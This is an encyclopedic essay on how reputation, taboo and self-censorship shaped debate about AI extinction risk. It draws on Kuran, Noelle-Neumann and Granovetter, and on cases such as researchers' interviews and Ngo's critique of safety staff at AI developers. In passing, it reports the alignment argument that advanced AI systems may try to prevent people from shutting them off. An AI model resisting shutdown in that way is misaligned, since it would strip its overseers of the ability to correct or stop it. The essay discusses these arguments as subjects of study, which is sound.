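# Reputation, Taboo and Status Norms in Debate about AI Safety

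## Reputation, status and taboo in a technical debate

Debate about AI safety concerns how advanced artificial intelligence could do severe harm and what people should do about it. Much of it is about the extinction-risk argument, the claim that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill or disempower everyone. The questions are largely technical, but the people who argue over them also hire one another, review one another's papers and decide on one another's grants. They care what colleagues, funders, employers and the public think of them, and that concern can affect which arguments they make, soften or leave unsaid.

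Academic machine-learning researchers need publications, grants and students to advance their careers, and they depend on other researchers for all three. A professor who warns of extinction may get newspaper coverage but lose the respect of a hiring committee that finds the subject speculative. Other participants write on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, or on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Readers of both sites vote on posts, and votes count for more when they come from writers whose own posts have received many votes. Writers can get jobs or grants because of a well-liked post, or be denied them because of a reputation for sloppy thinking.

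Staff at developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) could lose their salaries, their shares and their access to systems that outsiders cannot study. Grant-makers (the foundations and donors who pay for safety research) have less reason to fear for their income, but they need officials and other donors to trust their judgment, and the people they fund watch closely for what pleases them. Campaigners need members and attention, and for them the usual penalty can be reversed, since supporters may leave someone who sounds too mild.

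The safety community consists of overlapping groups of researchers, forum writers, funders and campaigners who work on severe risks from advanced AI. Ahmed and colleagues have studied how this community produces knowledge. Some of its members work for developers, whose commercial interests may shape the debate more than reputation does. The groups do not share one set of standards, so the same statement about extinction can raise a person's standing on a forum and lower it in a university department.

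Reputation is what others believe about a person's competence, honesty and judgment. Status is a person's rank in a group, which determines whose views people hear, fund and copy. A graduate student may have an excellent reputation among the few people who know their work but almost no status, while a famous laboratory head may keep high status for years after colleagues stop trusting their forecasts. A taboo is a subject or claim that people are penalized socially for raising, whatever the evidence for it. Colleagues who think less of someone for repeating a refuted claim are doing ordinary quality control, though this can look like a taboo from outside. Stigma is lasting disapproval attached to a belief, a job or a group. It stays with a person who holds the belief or job even when they say nothing about it, whereas colleagues may forget that someone once broke a taboo.

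### Private opinion and public speech

People who convey in public a preference that differs from the one they hold in private are engaging in what the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification, now the usual name for the gap between what people think and what they say. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why great revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. His later book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines the private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures". Kuran was writing about politics, but in the debate about AI the term usually also covers misrepresenting one's beliefs in public because of social pressure.

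Kuran treats the choice as a trade. A person with private preference *x* who declares *y* in public receives

V(*y* | *x*) = R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*)

where R is reputational utility, the rewards and punishments that come from being known for *y*, and N is the satisfaction of integrity, which shrinks as *y* moves away from *x*. Missing from the formula is any benefit from the political outcome itself. Kuran leaves it out on purpose, since one voice among millions hardly changes the outcome and each person knows it. Carried over to AI, this means that someone could care enormously whether the technology kills everyone and still find that the caring adds little to the case for speaking up. The assumption fits a graduate student better than it fits one of the few dozen researchers whose names journalists recognise.

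Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure; sixteen months later the monarchy fell. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile and publicly predicted victory, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran argues that opponents had kept their views to themselves while the opposition looked weak, so nobody, including the opponents themselves, knew how many there were. The surprise is well documented, but it does not by itself prove that the opposition had existed all along, because people may also have changed their minds quickly.

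The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann started from the fear of standing alone, whereas Kuran weighs rewards against integrity. *The Spiral of Silence* (1974) argues that people watch which opinions are gaining ground, and that those who sense theirs is losing become less willing to voice it. Their silence makes the opinion look weaker than it is, which discourages others who hold it from speaking. To test this, interviewers asked West Germans to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers raised a controversial subject. Among people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 53% of those who welcomed it said they would join the conversation, compared with 28% of those who saw it as a danger, even though the second group was much larger. The gap remained when Noelle-Neumann looked separately at people with and without an interest in politics.

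Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, did not fit this pattern. Both groups were clear minorities, but they were at least as willing to talk as the majority. Noelle-Neumann concluded that a long struggle can leave behind a hard core of people who have grown used to isolation and will not be quiet. Anyone who judges a shrinking camp by those who still speak for it is therefore judging it by its least typical members.

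An imaginary conversation on a train is weak evidence about real ones, and later research found a modest effect. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people perceived for their political opinions and how willing they were to express them, which accounts for about 1% of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.34 when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives. The effect was no weaker online than offline. None of the studies covered discussions of AI research, but if the pattern holds there, researchers who think their views are unpopular should be more reluctant to voice them over lunch with colleagues than on a conference stage.

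Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others believe. The psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term in 1931. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) describes Katz's survey of American college fraternities, in which most white members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities but wrongly believed they were alone in this view among a minority of members, and consistently voted to keep them out. It can also happen in a lecture, when a confused student keeps a hand down for fear of asking something stupid, sees no other hands, and concludes that everyone else has understood.

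Preference falsification can produce pluralistic ignorance but isn't necessary for it, since nobody in the lecture hall has lied. It can also arise when the people who speak most are unrepresentative of the group. At Vassar College around 1970, students overestimated how liberal their fellow students were, and the researcher who studied them attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and teachers. Miller reports the same pattern in prisons, where the most hardline guards and inmates tend to act as spokesmen for their side, and extends the reasoning to online communities. A forum where a few dozen people write most of the posts is an obvious place to look for it.

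Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what their peers think can change what they do. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) studied new students at Princeton, where most students were privately less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought their peers were. The researchers randomly assigned students to a discussion about this shared misperception or one about making responsible decisions. Four to six months later, those who had learned about the misperception reported drinking significantly less than the other group. The study relied on self-reports, and the university would not allow a comparison group that had no discussion. Even so, the result suggests that a norm can weaken when people learn how few of their peers privately support it.

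### Deciding what counts as science

Groups also decide which claims deserve an answer, and in a technical field they usually rule a claim out by calling it unscientific. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called this boundary-work, which means crediting science with selected characteristics in order to draw a social line that excludes a rival. The choice of characteristics depends on the rival. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and public lecturer, presented science as factual and useful when competing with the Church, and as abstract and pure when competing with engineering.

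Phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character, is the clearest of Gieryn's cases. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, the public regarded its champion, George Combe, as a legitimate scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies objected that phrenologists had religious ambitions, that their theory was too vague to test, and that only trained people could judge it. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to "produce a single practical anatomist who will consent to stake his reputation" on phrenology. Combe answered that the experts could not judge fairly because they had already declared their contempt, and invited the public to look at nature for themselves.

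Combe lost to the anatomists. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, the city's School of Arts closed its lecture halls to phrenologists, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Some phrenological ideas later entered respectable physiological psychology without him. Gieryn points out that the anatomists had careers to protect, because phrenologists claimed to offer the only complete science of man and would have taken over part of the anatomists' territory. A machine-learning researcher who calls the extinction-risk argument science fiction, or a forum writer who calls that researcher's objections unserious, may likewise be using the label to protect territory from rivals, and may also have good grounds for it.

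### How one person can silence ninety-eight others

People may stay silent out of fear, habit or professional interest, so a group's silence does not show that its members don't much care. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used simple arithmetic to show why a group's behaviour is an unreliable guide to its members' opinions. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the costs. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to apply to any yes-or-no choice whose cost depends on how many others make it. For instance, he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for going on strike than teachers with it.

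Suppose that 100 researchers all privately think a certain danger from AI is serious, and that they differ only in how many others must say so before they will. One needs nobody else to speak first, another needs one person, and so on up to 99. The first researcher speaks unprompted, which is enough for the second to speak. Two speakers are enough for the third, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

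If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person at 0 still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers, so the process stops. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, and opinion about the danger has not changed. Yet an observer would report widespread alarm in the outspoken group and one eccentric among 99 calm colleagues in the quiet one.

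The general rule is short. Let F(*r*) be the share of the group whose thresholds are at or below *r*. If a share *r*(*t*) is speaking now, the share speaking in the next round is

*r*(*t* + 1) = F[*r*(*t*)]

and the process comes to rest where F(*r*) = *r*. What decides the outcome is the exact spread of thresholds, and in particular whether there is a gap near the bottom. The average says little. Granovetter drew the moral that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

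The example assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly, which they do not. If any one of the silent 99 speaks anyway, there are two speakers, both people with a threshold of 2 join, and the chain starts again. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups whose members sometimes speak too early or fall silent when they should have spoken. They drew groups of 100 from a population whose thresholds followed a bell curve, with the spread at which outcomes in Granovetter's model are most erratic. When people followed their thresholds exactly, participation spread to nearly everyone in about a quarter of the groups and stalled in the rest. With an average error rate of about 3%, everyone in every group ended up taking part.

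That makes Granovetter's result somewhat less striking, though more so in some settings than in others. For thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, Macy and Evtushenko found that random errors made the outcome only modestly more predictable, and in groups of ten the errors made little difference. A research team or a foundation's staff is closer in size to ten people than to a thousand. People also respond to the colleagues they can see, so a field of thousands may behave like many small groups, each of which needs its own second person to speak before others follow.

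### Four reasons for not making an argument

The threshold model does not explain why a person's threshold is high. Granovetter noted that two people may have the same threshold because of quite different combinations of disadvantages and benefits. In the debate about AI safety, there are at least four reasons why a person might not make the extinction-risk argument, and accounts of silence often fail to distinguish them.

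Some people don't speak about AI risk because they have considered the argument and think it is wrong, or think the danger is too remote to deserve their time. They aren't hiding anything. Hearing more people speak up would affect their view only to the extent that it counts as evidence.

**Fear of social cost.** The person believes the argument, or takes it seriously, but expects colleagues to think less of anyone who makes it. Kuran's and Noelle-Neumann's theories mainly describe this case rather than the other three. The fear should weaken as more respected people speak up.

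Someone who fears losing income expects that speaking out will lose them a job, a grant or the value of company shares. An employer might end the contract even if colleagues admire what was said. Speaking alongside others therefore protects less against this loss than against colleagues' disapproval, unless so many speak that the employer cannot do without them.

A person may stay quiet about an argument they believe because they think that making it now, or in public, would do harm. It might draw more money into the race to build powerful systems, or turn officials against a modest rule they were about to adopt. Such a person may be brave and financially secure, and may be wrong about the effects.

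In real cases, the four reasons for staying quiet are mixed. The Edinburgh anatomists stood to lose both reputation and professional openings, and Kuran's reputational term R can include lost salary as well as social rejection. People also sometimes misjudge their own reasons. It is more comfortable to tell oneself "It would do harm" than "I was afraid", and someone who has stayed quiet for years may come to sincerely disbelieve the argument. In an organisation where most colleagues are convinced of the danger, any of the four reasons can just as easily keep a person from voicing doubts about the risk of extinction.

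### Why a social explanation does not refute a belief

Even if someone proved that a researcher dismisses extinction risk because colleagues would laugh at any other answer, the researcher could still be right. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from the genetic fallacy, and the dispute over phrenology shows why it is a mistake. The anatomists who shut out the phrenologist Combe had jobs and standing at stake. But Combe taught that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and when Hamilton measured, he found the reverse. Hamilton disliked phrenology, but that does not change which sex has the larger cerebellum. Combe compared himself with Galileo, and he was right that established experts had rejected Galileo too, but his own claims about skulls were wrong.

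Both sides of the AI debate can be accused of believing what benefits them. Sceptics can say that safety researchers' grants and standing depend on the belief that AI is dangerous, and safety researchers can say that the salaries of developers' staff depend on the belief that it is manageable. Both claims may be accurate, but neither is evidence about whether a system more capable than people would escape human control.

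Why people hold or state a view does matter when someone cites their word, or the number who agree, as evidence. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence that the room is at 20 degrees, although it may be. Similarly, if 500 researchers signed a statement because their friends had signed, the list is much weaker evidence than 500 separate judgments, and if 500 others kept quiet for fear of ridicule, their silence is poor evidence that they disagree. Learning this should make a reader less sure what researchers think, but it gives no reason to adopt the opposite view.

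Theories of hidden opinion are easy to misuse. Anyone with an unpopular view can claim that most people secretly share it but are afraid to say so, and silence will always seem to confirm the claim. Kuran warned that once a revolution has happened, a writer with a little imagination can make it fit almost any social theory. A claim that AI researchers privately fear extinction, or privately think the fear is absurd, needs evidence of their private opinions, such as an anonymous survey, a leaked message or a change in what someone says after leaving a job.

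## The view that mainstream AI research made extinction risk an embarrassing subject

Some people think that established AI researchers avoided the extinction-risk argument for fear of looking unserious. Because avoiding a subject leaves few records, they have to rely on recollections from inside laboratories, private interviews, and what famous scientists said late in their careers. Much of this evidence comes from the safety community, whose members may prefer to think their opponents were embarrassed rather than unconvinced.

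### Failed promises and science fiction

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. This did not happen, and funders cut their spending on AI in the 1970s and again around 1990, periods researchers call AI winters. Those who stayed in the field learned to promise less. Many said they worked on machine learning or computer vision and avoided mentioning "human-level AI", a machine that could do whatever people do with their minds, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Physicists could speculate about the distant future without hurting their careers, but in AI such talk sounded like the repeated, unmet promises of fusion power.

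The extinction-risk argument assumes that machines could become more capable than people. That idea was already embarrassing to discuss, so the argument was embarrassing too. A researcher who would not say in public that such machines were possible could hardly say that they might kill everyone.

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, had a panel of experts consider whether people might lose control of intelligent computers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the panel's conclusion. The panel had reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and doubted that either this or a large-scale loss of control would happen. But it also attributed the idea to "futurists and science-fiction authors", which placed it outside science, much as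 Edinburgh's anatomists had done with phrenology. A graduate student choosing a thesis topic would easily have understood that the subject was best avoided.

The label lasted through the 2010s, even though a few established academics, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, took up the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off researchers focused on existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compares the suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. (The main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI, also pays for a good deal of safety research, but the article is critical of the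 safety community.)

Some of the suspicion was directed at the people making the argument. Much of the early work appeared on LessWrong, beside posts on transhumanism and confident claims about how future AIs would reason. Krueger wrote there in 2023 that such claims led established researchers to think the site's users were very sure of themselves and very ignorant. Safety researchers outside universities often didn't submit to the usual conferences. Academics who ignored the argument because of where it appeared were taking a shortcut, as busy people do with most of what they could read.

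Yampolskiy, who has argued for years that advanced AI is dangerous, included in a survey a list of insults aimed at such warnings, among them "crypto-religious", "pseudoscientific", "technopanic", "paranoid" and "mental masturbation". The list gives a fair idea of the tone, but it is weaker evidence about AI researchers than it looks. Several of the most colourful items, including "megalomaniacal" and "nerd Apocalypse", come from one web developer, and "paranoid" comes from a comment on an article by the psychologist Steven Pinker. An anecdote in the same survey is better evidence. After a paper appeared on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it, worried that such a publication might affect the future development and funding of AI research.

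Some prominent AI researchers did express opinions on the subject. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) complained that newspapers kept quoting public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and pointed readers to a review of AI researchers' own views. The blogger Scott Alexander had compiled the review, including only full professors with highly cited papers and very well-respected scientists in industry. These criteria suggest that he expected doubtful readers to ask for prestigious sources.

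### Raising the subject at lunch

In mid-2022 people in and around the safety community argued on Twitter, and then on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, about why so few machine-learning researchers talked seriously about AGI. The argument began with the charge that groups building AGI knew the risks and went ahead anyway. One participant thought that these groups mostly didn't know the risks, because nobody had explained the case clearly enough. Another cited Upton Sinclair's remark that people have trouble understanding what they are paid not to understand.

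A third participant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 that has long warned about AI, thought neither explanation accounted for much. Dozens of introductions to the argument already existed, and researchers could have discussed it much more without coming close to having to resign. In this participant's view, the obstacle was that worried researchers seldom told colleagues, for fear of sounding like weird outsiders or seeming to attack the field. Scientists also had no custom of giving up a line of research because of what it might do decades later, so the worried ones felt nervous and alone. Few could see that others were worried too, which is the kind of gap that stops Granovetter's chain of 100.

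The same participant said that researchers are torn between wanting their work to sound important, which tempts them to talk AI up, and wanting to sound sober, which tempts them to talk it down. They avoid the conflict by arguing over whether "AGI" is the right word, promising to cure cancer without saying how, or putting everything off to some unspecified future. The participant added that some researchers call any discussion of the long-term future irresponsible speculation, even arguments that AGI is more than a century away. If accurate, this last observation is the most telling, because someone who only thinks AGI is distant has no reason to object when a colleague explains why. A taboo would discourage discussion on either side. But the observation rests on one advocate's impression, and nobody in the discussion offered data.

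A former employee of an AI laboratory at one of the largest technology companies replied that trying to talk to colleagues about large-scale risks was a faux pas, even over lunch. It was distracting, because the question was deep enough to pull people away from their work. It was rude, because it implied that a project everyone cared about might be harmful for reasons they had never thought of as their responsibility. It was also low-status, because it marked the speaker as one of "those LessWrong people", whom colleagues associated with opposition to progressive politics and indifference to the hardships of people who already exist. The group wasn't working on anything much like AGI at the time, so the complaint about distraction may have been fair, but the other two have little to do with whether the argument is sound.

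This writer had noticed that AI researchers could be quick to take a moral stand. That month, prominent members of the field signed an open letter censuring Yannic Kilcher, who had trained a language model on posts from an extremist board of the website 4chan and had it post more than 30,000 messages there without saying that it was a bot. The writer concluded that engineers take up the ethical problems for which people around them reward concern, and that better arguments about extinction would therefore achieve little. But the letter concerned something that had already happened, with a known culprit and a pile of messages to point to. People who respond to that and not to a forecast may just be asking for evidence. (The writer also held back a strategic suggestion for lack of standing on LessWrong, so machine learning was not the only place where people watched their words.)

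Others in the discussion doubted that embarrassment was the problem. One found the arguments weak and thought they were popular among effective altruists because the people who join conversations about AI are those who already worry about it. An employee of another big technology company said colleagues struggled so much to get machine learning to do anything useful that they couldn't imagine it improving itself.

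They also disagreed about what had made the subject easier to raise. The participant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute credited bluntness, arguing that in 2014 a careful article by Hawking had almost no effect, while Musk's offhand remark that AGI was "summoning the demon" had a large one. Another participant pointed out that Musk had been reacting to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a hedged academic book from Oxford University Press, and might have had much less impact without such a respectable book behind him.

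### Ninety-seven private conversations

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through lists of papers submitted to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and five through recommendations. Two-thirds worked only in universities, and 38 were doctoral students. Gates invited them to discuss the benefits and risks of AI, and did not mention AI safety in the invitation. In the interviews, Gates presented two arguments to most of them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. An assistant then tagged the transcripts for common responses.

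Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, at some point in the conversation 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. About three-quarters of all interviewees had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Thirty of those who accepted the argument had never heard of the alignment research on it. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

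These numbers fit the claim that the argument was spreading slowly because people rarely discussed it. More than half of the researchers granted the point in a private talk with a stranger, which carries little social risk. The numbers are much weaker evidence that stigma was the cause. None of the main questions was about whether people hid their views from colleagues. Gates reported a very low response rate, which biased the sample towards friendly people. The interviewer sometimes skipped questions to avoid annoying sceptics, and one person did most of the tagging, without systematic double-checking.

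Interviewees' objections were mostly about AI. Some expected researchers to solve alignment in the normal course of development, or testing to catch the failures, and others remarked that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other large-scale risks were worse. Among the 22% who said humanity would never build AGI, the most common reason was that they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Those who did not want to work on alignment said they had other skills and priorities, or would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Embarrassment is not among the main reasons in the analysis, though few people would volunteer it to an interviewer they had just met.

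### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Both began to warn loudly about extinction only in 2023. If fear of looking foolish had kept researchers this eminent quiet, it must have been strong.

In May 2023, The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reported that Hinton had retired from Google so that he could speak openly about the risks. He later told Zhao (2025) that he had left at 75 because he had always planned to retire then. The two explanations are compatible. In The Decoder (2023), he describes suddenly becoming aware that something really bad could happen, and says that Google had behaved as responsibly as a company can under capitalism but ultimately answered to its shareholders. Hinton thus describes a change of mind and an employer's constraints, and does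 not mention ridicule from colleagues.

In a 2025 talk, Bengio said that he should have seen the danger much earlier but had paid little attention to it. He said that ChatGPT and the thought of his grandson's future changed this.

Not everyone accepts such explanations. Krepps, a critic quoted by TechTarget, said that it could seem hypocritical of Hinton to speak up decades after he began working on the technology, since "he, of all people, should have seen where the technology was going". This criticism assumes that Hinton could have foreseen what most of his colleagues did not. Still, the two men's accounts do not rule out some influence from stigma. People rarely examine an argument that nobody around them discusses, and someone who never examined it will remember having no opinion rather than hiding one. That is speculation about their memories, and their own words better support the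 simpler explanation that the systems improved faster than they had expected.

### Sceptics who gave their reasons

Many established researchers openly gave reasons for rejecting the argument. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, catalogue these reasons at length to rebut them. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, thought the future was too uncertain for anyone to consider such concerns meaningfully, and preferred to work on clearly defined problems. The computer scientist Michael Littman did not object to raising awareness, but likened designing specific safeguards to trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". Others thought the danger depended on a long series of conditions, any one of which might not hold.

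Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that safeguards may take longer to develop than the machines, so work on them should start early even if the machines are far off. They also note that a ten- or twenty-year transition would be short in practice. AI has since advanced so quickly that the objection that the machines are far off has lost much of its force. But the objection was reasonable in 2015, and its later weakness is not evidence that Littman or Ng was hiding a private fear. Littman's point about context is harder to dismiss, because much current safety research consists of experiments on systems that did not exist when he made it.

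*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, a long-form interview programme whose guests include many scientists and executives. It paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about extinction and looked for the earliest premise on which each pair conflicted. In 37% of the conflicting pairs, that premise was a claim about cause and effect, and in about 1% it was a moral claim. The speakers disagreed mainly about whether designers can control what they build or whether advanced systems will develop properties that nobody planned. The method assumes that speakers are coherent but not that they are sincere, so it can't detect a guest who privately agrees with the other side. It does show that the sceptics had substantial arguments.

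### AI ethics, AI safety and the competition for respect

Another group, researchers in AI ethics, objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions about jobs, credit and policing. The dispute became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, but several AI ethics researchers attacked it for dwelling on speculative risks.

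Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe what the AI ethics and AI safety camps held against each other, while warning that the two camps are partly stereotypes and that their members overlap and support many of the same policies. Many of the complaints concern respect. People on the ethics side complained that the safety community was better organised and had captured money, students and the attention of government. They also said that its members dismissed discrimination as a "pet issue", or treated complaints about it as mere arguments about status. People on the safety side complained that their critics used pejoratives instead of arguments, calling the fear of extinction a fetish, a pseudo-religion or "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have compared with the actual agonies of the present. They also objected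 to being punished socially and professionally for raising their concerns in good faith.

Ethics researchers could also complain of being punished, and with particular bitterness. According to Bristow and colleagues, some of them suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at companies that now invest in the safety community's concerns or at least pay lip service to them. This complicates the idea that extinction risk carried a stigma of its own. Telling a technology company in those years that its product discriminated against minorities could also damage a career, even though the harm was present and measurable rather than speculative. Both kinds of critic may have been punished for bringing unwelcome news.

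The suspicion between the camps also comes from their different estimates of the risk. Ethics researchers generally consider the chance of runaway AI negligible, and a well-funded person warning of extinction looks like either a dupe or a publicist to someone who holds that view. Someone who thinks the chance is substantial sees a colleague who mocks the warning as reckless. Because each side judges the other's motives by a disagreement about facts, more civility would help only up to a point.

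### Fear of AI as status anxiety

Some critics offer a social explanation for the fear of AI itself. They argue that prominent men in science have usually been smarter than everyone around them, and that a machine smarter than they are threatens their rank and their sense of who they are, so these men campaign to suppress it and call the threat existential. Truong and colleagues found one speaker who argued this. Five said that other catastrophes deserved attention first, four that fear of doom led to harmful restrictions or crowded out real concerns, and two that claims of doom were invalid speculation. Among the pessimists, six speakers blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on safety. The study's summary of their reasoning includes self-censorship by researchers, though some of the six may not have mentioned it.

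One podcast guest argues that wounded pride leads clever men to exaggerate the danger of AI. This may be right, but Yampolskiy quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum for nearly the reverse view. Baum suggests that superintelligence could threaten people's sense of self-worth, and that for some of them this could be a significant reason to reject information about it, even if the information is true. Since wounded pride fits exaggeration and denial equally well, an observer can't use it to work out which of them it produced or which view of the danger is correct.

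### "Doomer" and "hoax"

Much of the stigma has faded within universities. Saphra told Transformer that safety research is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged at a summit in Britain that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher who raises the subject probably isn't the only one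 in the department who takes it seriously any more. Opinion surveys of this kind don't measure whether researchers know how many of their colleagues agree with them.

People now use the insults in politics too. "Doomer" has become so common that Truong and colleagues use it, in quotation marks, to name one side of the debate, with "boomer" for the other. The word stigmatizes the people it describes, and it covers both those who expect extinction with near certainty and those who think a one-in-ten chance is too high. The safety community has its own label. Yampolskiy speaks of "AI risk deniers" and compares them with people who deny climate change, which presumes a scientific consensus that, as the survey figures show, does not exist.

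On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In his November remarks, he conceded that AI has dangers, though not necessarily that extinction is one of them.

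The academics who called extinction risk a fringe subject thought its advocates were naive, while calling it a hoax accuses someone of lying. The accusation also threatens different people. A professor in Montreal loses little when an American president uses the word "hoax", and may even gain some sympathy from colleagues. An official in Washington who takes the extinction-risk argument seriously has more reason to keep it out of a memo.

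## The view that safety researchers stayed quiet to remain respectable

Members of the safety community have kept quiet too. Most took the extinction-risk argument seriously and said so among themselves, but for years few would publicly criticise the developers building the systems they feared, and many who advised governments did not mention extinction. Several insiders have since blamed a respectability strategy, in which people chose moderate claims and allies to keep influence with powerful institutions. Others think the strategy was sensible and that its critics underestimate the harm bluntness would have done.

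### Ngo's account of what went wrong

The most detailed criticism comes from Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021 and has since left both. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who set out to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more powerful, and that their colleagues let them.

Ngo starts with how people justified their work. The community's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. At first this plan stayed in the background. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for problems they could not solve even in a drastically simplified setting, and didn't try to trace each result to its effect on the world. As effective altruists moved into the field, people increasingly defended projects by their expected effect on how the arrival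 of AGI would go. Ngo thinks this invited self-deception, because the future could unfold in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the project they already wanted to do would help.

Ngo's main example is the overhang argument. If computer chips keep getting cheaper while AI research stands still, a single breakthrough could immediately run on a vast stock of hardware, and AI would leap ahead before anyone had time to adjust. Some safety researchers concluded that it was better to make progress early so that any later leap would be smaller. Ngo objects that they applied the argument to whatever they happened to be speeding up, whether algorithms, investment or public awareness, and assumed that a shortage of something else would eventually slow progress. He remembers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster work on algorithms would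 reduce the overhang. When Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the hardware, Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, though Altman could also have changed his mind.

A smaller example is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that taught a language model to browse the internet. As Ngo recalls, the safety rationale was that a model that could look things up would be more honest. That persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join, and OpenAI later used much of the project's code in ChatGPT. The rationale wasn't absurd, but researchers who only wanted a better product would have built much the same thing.

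Bad justifications do less damage when colleagues challenge them. Ngo says this didn't happen because people were extremely afraid to criticise anyone powerful in public, and because they followed a strong charity norm, the expectation that one assumes good faith and honest error in others before suspecting their motives. So even if many people privately suspected that someone was rationalising or lying, the suspicion never became common knowledge, which requires each person to know that the others know. This is close to the pluralistic ignorance that Katz found in the fraternities, except that here some people may also have avoided forming the suspicion at all. Ngo says he himself flinched away from the possibility that Altman's arguments were not sincere. He also admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he had joined OpenAI.

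Ngo's account gives Paul Christiano more attention than any other individual. Christiano worked out much of the theory behind the practical approach to alignment that developers adopted, and then worked at OpenAI. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from that period, only an endorsement of its safety team, although he understands that Christiano opposed some of the company's plans internally. He adds that he and most other safety researchers at OpenAI did no better. In his view, the trouble was that outsiders knew Christiano was thoughtful and had been right about important things, and counted this in favour of OpenAI's strategy. An employee's silence misleads people who take it for approval because they don't know that the employee never criticises the company.

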